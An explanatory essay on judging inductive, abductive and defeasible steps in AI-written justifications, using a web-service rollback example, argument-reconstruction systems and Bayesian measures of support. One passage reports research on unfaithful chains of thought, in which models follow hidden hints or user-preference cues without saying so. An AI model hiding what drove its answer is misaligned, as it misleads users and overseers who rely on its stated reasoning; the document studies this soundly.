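# Judging inductive and defeasible reasoning in AI-generated justifications

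## What makes a justification good when its conclusion is not guaranteed

A justification is the set of reasons that someone gives for an answer. When a user asks an AI system why a patient has a fever, or what to do about a broken server, the system often writes a series of claims that ends in a conclusion. Occasionally these claims form a proof, but more often they go from a few observations to a likely cause, from past cases to the next case, or from a rule that usually holds to a situation where it might not. Such reasoning can be excellent and still reach a false conclusion, so it needs its own standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Aristotle already held that people in practical life rely on generalisations that hold only "for the most part".

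Take a small case. A company's website has become slow, and an engineer asks an AI system what to do. The system recommends rolling back the latest release, which means returning to the previous version of the software, and it gives these reasons:

(1) The web service slowed at 14:05.

(2) A new release went live at 14:00.

(3) So the release probably caused the slowdown.

(4) Rolling back a release normally removes a slowdown it caused.

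(5) So rolling back will probably restore speed.

Claims (1), (2) and (4) are premises, which the system states without support. It infers (3) from (1) and (2), and then infers (5) from (3) and (4). Neither step guarantees its conclusion, because a release and a slowdown could occur five minutes apart by coincidence, and "normally" allows for exceptions. Yet most engineers would rightly take the argument seriously.

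### Valid, sound, strong, cogent, defeasible

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* uses the standard example: Socrates is a man; all men are mortal; so Socrates is mortal. Validity depends only on the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have false premises. Hurley's *A Concise Introduction to Logic* gives an example in which both are false: all automakers are computer manufacturers; United Airlines is an automaker; so United Airlines is a computer manufacturer. A sound argument, such as the one about Socrates, is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is true.

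Inductive strength is how probable the premises make the conclusion when they do not guarantee it. Texas A&M University's *Inductive Logic* gives an example: nine in ten American women aged 40 reach 50, and Helen is an American woman of 40, so she will reach 50. Unlike validity, which is all or nothing, strength comes in degrees, which probability can express as numbers. Drawing three ripe apples at random from a barrel of 100 weakly supports the claim that all 100 are ripe, and drawing eighty ripe ones supports it far better. Hurley calls an argument strong if its premises make the conclusion more than 50 percent likely, which is a low threshold for anyone who has to act on the conclusion.

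An argument's strength is easy to confuse with the probability of its conclusion. Hurley gives the example of arguing that industrial productivity will probably increase because inflation has reduced the value of the dollar for fifty years. The premise is true and the conclusion may well be probable, but the argument is weak because the premise has no bearing on the conclusion. A reader who already believes the conclusion can easily miss this.

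A cogent argument is inductively strong, has acceptable premises and leaves out no relevant evidence. In Hurley's example of the last condition, someone argues that a swim in the Caribbean today would be fun because swimming there usually is, and today the water is warm, the surf gentle and the currents harmless. The argument is not cogent if several large dorsal fins are cutting through the water, because the premises leave them out. The Texas A&M notes require only strength and true premises for cogency, and treat knowingly omitting evidence as a separate fallacy. But the fins matter to someone deciding whether to swim, whether or not the speaker knew about them. Requiring "acceptable" premises is also more practical than requiring "true" ones because, as Hurley concedes, there are a great many premises whose truth nobody can establish.

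Reasoning is defeasible when it is reasonable to accept now but new information could require us to withdraw it. The philosopher John Pollock, who built much of the modern theory, gives the example of someone who concludes that a wall is grey because it looks grey, then learns that it is a white wall in dim light. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock distinguishes this kind of reasoning from deduction by what a person has to give up when they reject the conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must also reject a premise. But someone who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white must drop that conclusion on seeing a black one, while keeping every earlier observation.

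### Why one more premise can ruin a strong argument

A valid argument stays valid whatever premise one adds to it. An argument is valid if its conclusion holds in every possible situation where its premises hold, and a further premise can rule out some of those situations but cannot add new ones. Logicians call this property monotonicity and write it as "if A ⊢ B, then A, C ⊢ B", where ⊢ means "entails". Even a premise that contradicts the others leaves the argument valid, because no situation satisfies all the premises and so there can be no counterexample, though the argument can no longer be sound.

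Adding a premise can weaken an inductively strong argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) suggests thinking of support as the proportion of possible situations making the premises true in which the conclusion is also true. An extra premise shrinks that set of situations, but it may remove mostly those in which the conclusion is true. The Texas A&M notes give two arguments about a runner named Rebekah. In the first, 95 percent of women over 30 cannot run a mile in under five minutes, and Rebekah is a woman over 30, so she cannot. In the second, 80 percent of world-class marathoners among women over 30 can, and Rebekah is one of them, so she can.

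Suppose that 950 of 1,000 women over 30 cannot run the mile in that time. Suppose also that ten of the 1,000 are world-class marathoners, and that eight of those ten can. If we know only that Rebekah is a woman over 30, the support for "Rebekah cannot" is 95 percent. If we then learn that she is a world-class marathoner, the support falls to two in ten, or 20 percent, even though none of the original premises has turned out to be false.

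Unlike two sound arguments, two strong arguments with true premises can have contradictory conclusions. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, showed how easy it is to produce such a pair. John Jones has a streptococcus infection and takes penicillin. Almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin, so Jones is almost certain to recover quickly. But one can also define a class made up of Jones's case and the rare cases in which penicillin did not bring a quick recovery. Almost every case in that class is a failure, so by the same pattern Jones is almost certain not to recover quickly. Hempel also built a version that does not mention Jones, only his exact height, age, weight and so forth. The flaw in the original version is that Jones's case belongs to the class whether he recovers or not, so a doctor learns nothing from hearing that it belongs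 there. One cannot see this flaw from the form of the argument, only by asking what the premises add to everything else one knows about the patient.

The usual answer to such cases is the requirement of total evidence, under which inductive reasoning must use all the relevant evidence available. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, distrusted this requirement. He pointed out that people forecast the weather and catch balls without listing their evidence, and that deductive logic needs no such rule, so he was suspicious of adding a wholly new principle for induction. He proposed instead to state each conclusion relative to its evidence. A man's probability of living another fifteen years given that he is between 50 and 60 differs from his probability given that he is between 55 and 65, but the two do not conflict because each is relative to its own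 evidence.

That removes the contradiction, but it doesn't tell an insurer which number to use. An insurer who knows both facts should use neither number, but the figure for men between 55 and 60. The requirement of total evidence applies again as soon as someone has to rely on a conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap, the philosopher most closely associated with the requirement, likewise placed it in the methodology of induction, meaning the rules for using inductive logic. Suppes's point about unlisted evidence carries less weight against a person checking a written justification, who doesn't have to list everything known about the web service and only has to notice a missing fact that would change the verdict.

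### Five kinds of step

Generalisation is reasoning from a sample to a population. In the *Inductive Logic* entry's example, 62 percent of a random sample of 400 registered voters favour a candidate. This supports, with a probability of at least 0.95, the conclusion that between 57 and 67 percent of all registered voters favour the candidate. The argument needs the sample's size and the proportion found in it, and it needs the sample to be random because otherwise the 0.95 has no basis.

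Inference from a statistic to a case goes in the opposite direction, from a population to one of its members. Pollock calls it the statistical syllogism: things of a certain kind very probably have some property, this thing is of that kind, so it has the property. The arguments about Helen and Rebekah are of this type, and Rebekah's shows the typical weakness of such arguments, which is that everyone belongs to many populations at once.

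Abduction is inference from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. Charles Sanders Peirce, who gave it its logical form, described it roughly as follows: a surprising fact is observed; if some hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, traces how later philosophers required more. For Gilbert Harman, one accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Peter Lipton divided the inference into two steps, generating candidate explanations and then choosing among them. Claim (3) about the web service is an abduction. Under Peirce's pattern, the timing justifies suspecting the release. The word "probably" makes a stronger claim, and to justify it the system would have to compare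 the release with other possible causes, none of which it mentions.

In an argument from analogy, we infer that something has a property because a similar thing has it. Hurley gives a deliberately weak example, in which Marquis de la Tour probably sells for over $100 a bottle because Dom Pérignon does and both are French champagnes. The two wines are similar, but a shared country of origin does little to determine price.

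A rule with exceptions, such as "birds fly", describes what normally happens, whereas a statistic describes how often it happens. The *Defeasible Reasoning* entry reports an argument by Nicholas Asher and Francis Jeffry Pelletier that "birds fly" could remain true even if a freak accident left every surviving bird unable to fly. Applying such a rule therefore requires checking whether the case at hand is a normal one. Claim (4) is a rule of this sort, and (5) applies it. The rule covers only slowdowns that the release caused, so without (3) it gives no reason to expect that a rollback will help.

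These kinds of reasoning are not sharply distinct. Harman thought generalising from instances was a special case of inference to the best explanation, while others classify abduction as a form of induction. The *Defeasible Reasoning* entry uses "defeasible" narrowly, for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. It leaves out abduction, analogy and scientific induction, though it grants that the exclusion is partly artificial. The wider sense, which includes them, is more useful for AI justifications, which mix all of these kinds.

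The distinction between deductive and inductive arguments is disputed. Many textbooks call an argument deductive if its author intends it to be conclusive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that intentions are often hidden and that wording is a poor guide to them. For example, the "must" in "Most outfielders bat over .250, so he must have been batting over .250" suggests certainty, but the premises don't guarantee the conclusion. The encyclopedia proposes skipping the classification and asking how well the premises support the conclusion. This approach suits language models particularly well, since it is unclear what a model's intention would be.

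### Two ways for a step to fail

A defeater is information that makes it unreasonable to keep a defeasible conclusion. Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, as a black swan is for the conclusion that all swans are white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the premises do not support the conclusion in this case. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) gives the classic example. An object looks red, which is a reason to think that it is red. Then one learns that red lights are shining on it, which can make things look red when they are not. The object's look no longer supports the conclusion that it is red. But the lights are not a reason to think that it is some other colour, since a red object would look red under them too.

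A rebutting defeater gives some reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion, whereas an undercutting defeater only removes the support that this argument gave it. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from an undercutting defeater that the object is not red. An undercutting defeater also doesn't cast doubt on the premises. In another of Pollock's examples, an ornithologist called Herbert says that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend then says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert did say it, and he may even be right by accident, but his statement is no longer a good reason to believe that not all swans are white.

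### Right answer, good argument, faithful report

The title of Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) combines three questions worth separating: whether the answer is right, whether the stated argument is good, and whether the model reached its answer the way the text describes.

A single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of the argument behind it, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion and a good one can have a false conclusion. Suppose the engineer rolls back the release, the rollback happens to restart the servers, and the restart clears a fault unrelated to the release. Speed returns, so (5) was true, but (3) was false, and the success doesn't support the step that led to (5). Or suppose vandals damaged ninety percent of the cars in a parking lot last night, and Michael's car was there. The conclusion that they damaged his car is well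 supported, even though it may be among the ten percent they left alone. Over many cases, outcomes do reflect the quality of the arguments, because conclusions with 90 percent support should turn out true about nine times in ten.

A separate question is whether the text faithfully reports how the model reached its answer, and the recent evidence is discouraging. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer while the chain of thought stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 openly downloadable models cues about a user's preferences, such as political ones. When answers followed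 the cue, every model was less likely to say it had decided to tailor the answer if the cue came through a software tool than if it came in the user's message. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, examined single steps by having a model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached its original answer. Two self-checking remarks in one geometry solution read almost alike, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance of that answer from about 52 to about 94 percent. When the more capable language models tried to identify the important steps from the text, they did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance the measurements allowed. According to the review of earlier work in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others,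 but far from perfectly so.

Judging a justification means judging the argument on the page, which can be good or bad whether or not the text faithfully reports the model's reasoning. Whether a release at 14:00 is good evidence about a slowdown at 14:05 depends on releases, servers and what else happened that afternoon. The engineer can investigate all of these without knowing what happened inside the model.

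## Taking the justification apart into premises and steps

Judging a justification starts with finding out what it claims and what each claim rests on. To do this, the evaluator first splits the text into single inferences, then links each claim to the claims it rests on, then writes out the unstated premises, and finally labels each step as deductive, inductive, abductive or rule-based. A rule-based step applies a rule that has exceptions.

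The web-service justification was already split into five numbered claims. An AI system might instead have put all five claims and both inferences into one sentence: "The slowdown at 14:05 came right after the 14:00 release, so the release is probably the cause, and a rollback, which normally fixes this, should restore speed."

### Splitting and linking

A new step begins wherever the text draws a new claim from others. Words like "so" help locate these steps, but the sentence above contains one "so" and two inferences. The second inference, from the cause to the remedy, is introduced only by "and". A reader who doesn't split the sentence can give it only one verdict, even though the diagnosis could be good and the remedy bad.

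*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a suite of tests of abduction, uses a language model to split a chain of thought into steps. The model receives the question, any answer options and the chain of thought, and returns a list of steps and the number of steps. It must copy each step character for character, which prevents it from improving the argument. If the chain already marks its steps, such as with numbers or bullets, the model keeps those boundaries. Otherwise it starts a new step at each "inferential move". Later prompts ask for one rating per step, and the software rejects any list of ratings that is the wrong length.

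This rule makes the splitting easier to reproduce, but it would leave the sentence above whole if the system had written it as a single numbered item. Salimi and colleagues read random samples of their judge models' output and revised the prompts, but they did not systematically measure the judges' quality, so there is no figure for how often the splits are correct. This uncertainty affects any result that depends on counting steps, including their finding that longer chains tend to have less accurate answers.

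*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule, requiring the model to separate inferences even if the original text combines several in one step. This rule is better for judging arguments, provided that the original wording stays alongside for comparison.

Linking is simpler. Here, (1) and (2) support (3), and (3) and (4) together support (5). The links show how far an error spreads. If the release actually went live at 15:00, (3) and (5) lose their support but (4) does not. In VeryTrace, each step cites its premises by identifier only, and a program checks that no step cites a later one or depends on itself.

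VeryTrace checks a model's written reasoning about a problem. One language model extracts the facts and assumptions from the problem without seeing the reasoning, so it can't invent facts to fit the reasoning. A model then translates the reasoning into linked steps, a program recomputes the calculations, and another model checks the rest. VeryTrace then gives a verdict and locates each error, and the original model can use this feedback to try again up to five times. With the strongest of three models tested, accuracy rose from 83 to 90 percent on competition mathematics, from 60 to 89 percent on robot planning, and from 36 to 70 percent on working out family relationships from stories. The mathematics test had only 30 problems, so the gain there was two problems. On the family stories, a simpler method in which the model writes questions to check its own work did equally well.

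In a separate test on school mathematics, VeryTrace wrongly accepted 9.7 percent of flawed solutions and wrongly rejected 11.4 percent of correct ones. Its exact checks also matter less when the reasoning is in words. Zhong and colleagues report that mechanical checks of computation accounted for 80.7 percent of cases in the competition mathematics but 2.8 percent in the family stories, which are closer to a justification about a slow server.

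### Writing out what the text leaves unstated

A reader can find an unstated premise by asking what would undermine the step even if all its stated premises were true. Claim (3) has two such premises. One is that the release changed something the slow service uses. The more important one is that nothing else explains the slowdown as well as the release does. If a marketing email had tripled the traffic at 14:03, (1) and (2) would still be true, but the extra traffic would be another plausible explanation for the slowdown.

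| Claim | Rests on | Unstated premises | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3) The release probably caused the slowdown | (1), (2) | (A) The release changed something the slow service uses. (B) Nothing else explains the slowdown as well. | Abductive |
| (5) Rolling back will probably restore speed | (3), (4) | (C) This release is not an exception to rule (4). | Rule-based |

An exception under (C) would be a release that changed the database so that the previous version could no longer read it. The example has no deductive or inductive step, but it could have had both. The system could have deduced "The slowdown began five minutes after the release" from the two times. Supporting (4) on the grounds that rollbacks had fixed the last nine slowdowns of this kind would have been an inductive step.

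In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) automated the search for missing premises. Their system, VeriCoT, takes a question, any source documents and a chain of thought. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the earlier statements contradict the step or entail it. If they do neither, the language model proposes premises from the documents or from common sense. The system discards any that conflict with what it has already accepted, and the solver tests whether the step follows once the rest are added.

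VeriCoT lists the unstated premises that a chain of reasoning relies on, with their sources. For example, if a chain goes from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023", VeriCoT supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. It labels each step that fails as contradicting earlier statements, lacking sufficient support, or not translating into logic.

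Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles, tax law and biomedical questions. With premise generation switched off, no more than 3.3 percent of the chains passed in any area, which suggests that ordinary reasoning leaves many premises unstated. With it on, 45 percent passed on the puzzles, 15 percent on tax law and 25 percent on biomedicine. On the puzzles, 94 percent of the chains that passed had the right answer, while the published rates imply about 61 percent for those that failed. But on the biomedical questions, the same calculation gives 84 percent for chains that passed and 80 percent for those that failed, so a failed check was almost no evidence that the answer was wrong.

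A model judge found 84 to 93 percent of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the area, but only 77 to 81 percent necessary. The solver proves only that the translated steps follow from the premises, not that the premises are true or the translation is accurate.

### The premise that makes any argument valid

The premise about ages is a good one because it covers everybody and a reader can check it without knowing anything about Charlie. But another kind of premise can close any gap. For example, someone might argue that the soup shortage caused the service to slow, because the canteen ran out of soup at 14:00 and the service slowed at 14:05. Adding the premise "If the canteen ran out of soup at 14:00 and the service slowed at 14:05, then the soup shortage caused the slowdown" makes the argument valid but no better, because anyone who doubted the original step has the same reason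 to doubt the new premise.

The same thing happens to reasonable arguments. Suppose releases cause seven in ten of the slowdowns that begin within minutes of them, and the engineer knows nothing else about this one. The step from (1) and (2) to (3) then has a strength of 70 percent. Suppose the engineer then adds the connecting premise "if (1) and (2), then the release caused the slowdown". In first-order logic, "if A, then C" is false only when A is true and C is false. Since the engineer is certain of (1) and (2), the connecting premise has a 70 percent chance of being true, the same as the strength of the original step.

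If the original premises are uncertain, the connecting premise's probability is higher than the step's strength. Its probability is 1 − P(A) × (1 − s), where P(A) is the probability that the original premises are true and s is the strength of the step. If the engineer is only 50 percent sure of the recorded times and the step's strength is 70 percent, the connecting premise has a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.3, or 85 percent. A judge who rated that premise by itself would overrate the step only because the original premises were uncertain.

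In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) deliberately use connecting premises. Their system, GAAR, turns an argument of up to a few paragraphs into a list of premises and a conclusion. A language model looks for fallacies and writes out the premises, and then a solver checks validity and removes premises that no proof needs. A model judge checks whether the result is accurate, complete and free of anything superfluous, and sends it back if not. An earlier version had misrepresented 80.6 percent of inductive arguments as deductive ones. GAAR instead has a template for each type of argument, and the templates for induction, analogy and abduction all end in a connecting premise.

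Ryu and colleagues created the Arguinas dataset by running GAAR on 3,175 arguments from sources including debating handbooks and newspaper debates. The average argument has about eight premises, and a language model classified 41 percent of the premises as unstated. On the test arguments, all of GAAR's reconstructions were valid, compared with 39 to 81 percent for models that were only prompted. GAAR's perfect score is unsurprising, because the connecting premise guarantees that a valid version exists and GAAR keeps revising until the solver accepts one. A model judge found GAAR more faithful to the original text than the earlier version in 79 percent of the comparisons that were not ties, but more faithful than the best prompted model in only 51 percent.

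Arguinas did prove useful for training. Two small models trained on it before the target task scored higher than versions trained on the target task alone, on all seven tasks in the study. The larger model's score for judging legal arguments rose from 54.7 to 62.9, though several of the other gains were under one point. Training models to write out premises seems to help, regardless of one's view of connecting premises.

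The connecting premise in GAAR's template for abduction can hide an assumption. For the web service, the template would list (1) and (2), then "the release explains the slowdown", and then "if all this is so, the release caused the slowdown". The argument is valid, but it omits premise (B), that nothing else explains the slowdown as well as the release does. An engineer who checked only the listed facts would not look for the marketing email.

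A premise is worth adding if the argument relies on it and someone could investigate it separately from the step. (A) and (B) qualify because the engineer can look up what the release changed and what else happened that afternoon. (C) qualifies only in part, because the engineer can check the obvious exceptions but nobody can list every possible one. The premise should also be no broader than the argument needs. Ryu and colleagues give the example of a reconstruction that turns "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" into "All medicines reduce cold symptoms".

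The step should stay non-deductive if only a plainly false connecting premise or universal rule would make it valid, such as "releases cause every slowdown that follows them". Adding (B) gives the engineer something to check, but it doesn't make the step to (3) valid, because the best available explanation can still be wrong. The label "abductive" is a reminder that some doubt will remain after the check.

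### Which systems treat a probable step as an error

At least as described, VeryTrace has four types of step: COMPUTE, ASSUME, DEDUCE and CONCLUDE. The abduction in (3) therefore has to go under DEDUCE, and the auditing model must then say whether the claim logically follows from its premises, which strictly speaking it doesn't.

VeriCoT is stricter still. One chain about tax law included the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications", and the step failed because the solver's language cannot express a mere possibility. The "probably" in (3) and (5) would presumably fail for the same reason. After receiving the error report, the model deleted the remark and the chain passed. The remark was dispensable in that case, but feedback of this kind rewards a model for dropping its hedges. If the evidence shows only that the release probably caused the slowdown, dropping "probably" makes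 the justification worse.

GAAR accepts probable steps but presents them as valid arguments, so a reader has to examine the connecting premise to see that a step is only probable. AbductionBench uses judges to record features such as how often a reasoning chain hedges or compares hypotheses, and does not test for validity.

*WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring inductive strength. It scores how well scientific peer reviewers support their claims. For each claim that has evidence, one language model writes out the warrant, meaning the unstated assumption that links the evidence to the claim, and another rates its plausibility from 1 to 4. On 50 reviews, the score had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, against 0.70 for an older score that checks only whether evidence is present. However, both scores are also multiplied by the length of the review,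 and length alone had a correlation of 0.77. When random numbers replaced the plausibility ratings, the typical correlation was 0.79. The method also oddly gives a claim full marks if the model fails three times to write an acceptable warrant. Rating the link is the right approach to a step like (3), but these results are poor evidence that models can do it well.

### Dividing the checks between programs and models

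Taking a justification apart this way produces a graph, with claims as points and arrows showing support. The graph can contain mistakes, and most systems rely on another language model to catch them. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested how well this works. They took 112 short texts with argument graphs already drawn up by people, and planted one of four defects in copies of these graphs: a missing field, a duplicate identifier, a link to a claim that does not exist, or a circular chain of support. Gemini 3.7 Flash then reviewed every graph three times.

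It caught nearly all the planted defects, including 97 percent of the circles, but wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs. It also gave different verdicts on identical requests for 6.2 percent of the correct graphs. An ordinary program found every planted defect with no false alarms, and took about a millisecond per graph instead of nearly three seconds.

False alarms at this rate matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 graphs are defective. A reviewer that caught all 50 and objected to 9.8 percent of the other 950 would raise about 143 objections, of which 93 would be wrong. A system that revised its graphs after every objection would mostly be revising correct ones.

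Bąba and Chudziak conclude that exact programs should check everything they can decide, models should then review only what is left, and people should settle what the models can't. For the web service, a program can confirm that each link points to an existing claim, that the links form no circles, that quoted words occur in the original text, and that every label is one of the four permitted. A model or a person has to judge whether (B) fairly states what the argument relies on. The study covers one model and graphs of at most ten points, so the reviewer might miss more defects in longer justifications.

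This works only with a written list of permitted labels. When a model labeled each argument's type without a fixed list, it used labels from outside the intended scheme in 24 of the 112 graphs, and neither the program nor the reviewer had a standard for rejecting them.

The reviewer also raised false alarms more often on graphs that contained exceptions, at 13.8 percent against 5.6 percent for the rest. It sometimes mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. The blocking premises are undercutting defeaters, so a person should check them even if a model reviews the rest of the graph.

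## How strongly the premises support one step

An argument graph shows which claims support which others, but not how well. In *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) give an example in which one person says a book is in the library and another replies that it isn't, because the moon is made of cheese. On a graph, this reply would look like any other objection. A reader has to consider how its content bears on the claim to see that it is worthless. Probability offers a way to measure that bearing.

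### Two different quantities

The step from the timing, in (1) and (2), to claim (3), that the release probably caused the slowdown, raises two questions. How probable is it, given the timing, that the release was the cause? And how much did the timing raise that probability? According to the blog Error Statistics, Carnap noticed that "to confirm" can mean either "making firm" or "making firmer".

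How probable a conclusion is given the premises is separate from how much the premises raise its probability. Hurley's argument from inflation to productivity may have a probable conclusion, but its premise doesn't raise that probability. Evidence can also greatly raise the probability of something that remains unlikely. If releases caused only one in a hundred slowdowns, the timing could make this release fifteen times as likely to be the cause, and the probability would still be only 15 percent.

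Calculating either quantity for (3) takes three numbers, none of which the justification provides. Suppose releases cause 30 percent of the company's slowdowns, 90 percent of those slowdowns begin within five minutes of the release, and 5 percent of all other slowdowns begin within five minutes of a release. Out of 1,000 slowdowns, releases then cause 300, and 270 of those have this timing. Of the other 700, 35 have it by coincidence. So releases cause 270 of the 305 slowdowns with this timing, or 88.5 percent.

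In symbols, h is the hypothesis that the release caused the slowdown, ¬h is the hypothesis that it did not, and e is the evidence about the timing. P(h) is the prior, meaning the probability of h before taking the evidence into account, and P(h | e) is the posterior, meaning its probability given the evidence. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / [P(e | h) × P(h) + P(e | ¬h) × P(¬h)]

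= 0.90 × 0.30 / (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 0.885

The posterior is the inductive strength of the step. It replaces the 70 percent used earlier, which was simply an assumption.

### Four ways to measure the rise

The difference measure subtracts the prior from the posterior, P(h | e) − P(h). For (3) it is 0.885 − 0.30, or 0.585.

The ratio measure divides the posterior by the prior, P(h | e) / P(h), which gives 2.95.

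The likelihood ratio is P(e | h) / P(e | ¬h), or 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. This timing is eighteen times as probable if the release was the cause as it is if something else was. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. The odds that the release was the cause therefore rise from 3:7 to 54:7, which corresponds to a probability of 54/61, again 0.885.

Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, proposed the measure Z, which divides the rise in probability by the largest possible rise: [P(h | e) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)]. For (3), Z is 0.585 / 0.70, or 0.84, so the timing removes about 84 percent of the initial doubt. When the evidence lowers the probability of the hypothesis, the divisor is P(h) and Z is negative.

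These measures can disagree about which of two arguments gives more support:

| Measure | From 0.90 to 0.99 | From 0.10 to 0.50 | Larger for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.09 | 0.40 | the second |
| Ratio | 1.1 | 5 | the second |
| Likelihood ratio | 11 | 9 | the first |
| Z | 0.90 | 0.44 | the first |

The first argument raises the probability that its conclusion is true only slightly, from 90% to 99%, but it cuts the probability that the conclusion is false from 10% to 1%. The second raises the probability of an unlikely conclusion to 50%. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on what the reader wants to know.

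Such disagreements are common. Crupi and colleagues constructed four arguments that eight measures rank in eight different orders. The argument that raises the probability of its conclusion from 15 to 48 percent ranks first on the difference measure. The one that raises it from 2 to 32 percent ranks first on the likelihood ratio, and the one that raises it from 70 to 98 percent ranks first on Z.

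Crupi and colleagues chose among the measures by requiring that a conclusive proof always score higher than anything short of proof. The difference measure fails this test because proving a conclusion that was already 90 percent probable raises its probability by only 0.10, far less than the gain from inconclusive evidence that raises a probability from 0.10 to 0.50. The ratio measure also fails, while Z and the likelihood ratio pass. Crupi and colleagues prefer Z because they also require that two claims that count against each other do so equally. For example, an ace is not a face card, so each description rules out the other to the same degree. This symmetry is appealing in a general theory of evidence, but it matters less for checking a justification, where it is already clear which claims are the premises and which is the conclusion.

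### Arguments that depend on the measure

Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, found that many arguments about evidence hold under only some measures of confirmation. These arguments therefore rely on an unstated premise about which measure is right.

One well-known case concerns irrelevant additions to a claim. Intuitively, the timing supports "the release caused the slowdown" better than "the release caused the slowdown and the canteen ran out of soup", and philosophers have used probability to explain why. Suppose the canteen runs out of soup on one day in ten, regardless of how the computer servers perform. Adding the soup reduces the difference measure from 0.585 to 0.0585 and the likelihood ratio from 18 to about 3.1. But the ratio measure stays at 2.95, because the addition divides both the prior and the posterior by ten. So the explanation works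 only for someone who has already rejected the ratio measure.

The same problem could affect comparisons of AI systems. If one system tends to strengthen conclusions that were already probable and another tends to make unlikely conclusions plausible, which one appears to reason better could depend on the measure of support used. Anyone who publishes such a ranking should say which measure it uses and whether the order changes under another.

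### The case for using probability

Hahn and Oaksford argue in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006) that probability should be the general standard for how much an argument ought to convince us. Their main evidence is that probability explains why arguments of the same form can differ so much in quality. Hartmann and Trpin illustrate this in *Confirmation, Coherence and the Strength of Arguments* (2023) with two arguments that a treatment works. In the first, the treatment has worked in the only trial so far, and in the second, it has worked in all 5,000 trials. Neither argument is valid, so deductive logic can't explain why the second is better.

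Probability can measure how strongly the premises support a conclusion. Suppose that an effective treatment cures 90 percent of patients and that half of all patients would recover anyway. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.50, or 1.8, in favor of the treatment being effective. If the trials are independent, the ratios multiply, so ten successes have a ratio of about 357, and 5,000 successes have a ratio with more than a thousand digits. Long before 5,000, chance is no longer the main worry, and a sensible reader would ask whether the trials were really independent and whether someone left out the failures.

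Hahn and Oaksford apply the same approach to arguments from ignorance, which textbooks often list as a fallacy. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a bad argument, but "this drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects appeared in the tests" can be a good one if the tests would have revealed toxic effects. Suppose a test correctly clears 95 percent of safe drugs. If it detects 95 percent of toxic ones, a clear result is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, times as probable for a safe drug as for a toxic one. If it detects only 10 percent of toxic ones, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and a clear result is almost no evidence that the drug is safe. Likewise, when an AI system concludes that a database is fine because the logs contain no database errors, the engineer should ask how often a database fault would appear in those logs.

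Hahn and Oaksford rightly say that the circular argument "God exists, because God exists" is valid but poor, because it changes nobody's mind. The formulas above don't capture this flaw. They measure what would happen if someone learned that the premise was true, and learning that God exists would settle the matter. The argument fails because a person who doubts the conclusion has no reason to accept the premise. A high score for a step therefore doesn't show that its premises deserve belief.

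Another part of their case is that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept combinations of bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose exactly one of two men hit the other, and someone is 60 percent confident that it was the first man and 50 percent confident that it was the second. That person would pay $6 for a bet that returns $10 if the first man did it and $5 for the same bet on the second, spending $11 to get back $10. This is a good reason to keep one's degrees of belief consistent, but consistent beliefs can still be inaccurate, as when someone is 99 percent sure that the wrong man did it and 1 percent sure that the right man did.

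Hahn and Oaksford themselves say only that the approach is promising, not that anyone has established it as a complete theory of argument strength.

### Relevance, sufficiency and acceptability

Specialists in informal logic, which studies everyday arguments, usually call an argument cogent if its premises are relevant, sufficient and acceptable. Godden and Zenker (2016), in *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, translate these conditions into probabilities. A premise is relevant, in the sense of supporting the conclusion, if P(h | e) is greater than P(h). Premises are sufficient if they raise the conclusion's probability from below a threshold to at least that threshold. A premise is acceptable if its own probability reaches a threshold. The thresholds depend on the situation. With the rates above, the timing is sufficient for (3) if the engineer needs to be 80 percent sure, but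 not if the threshold is 95 percent.

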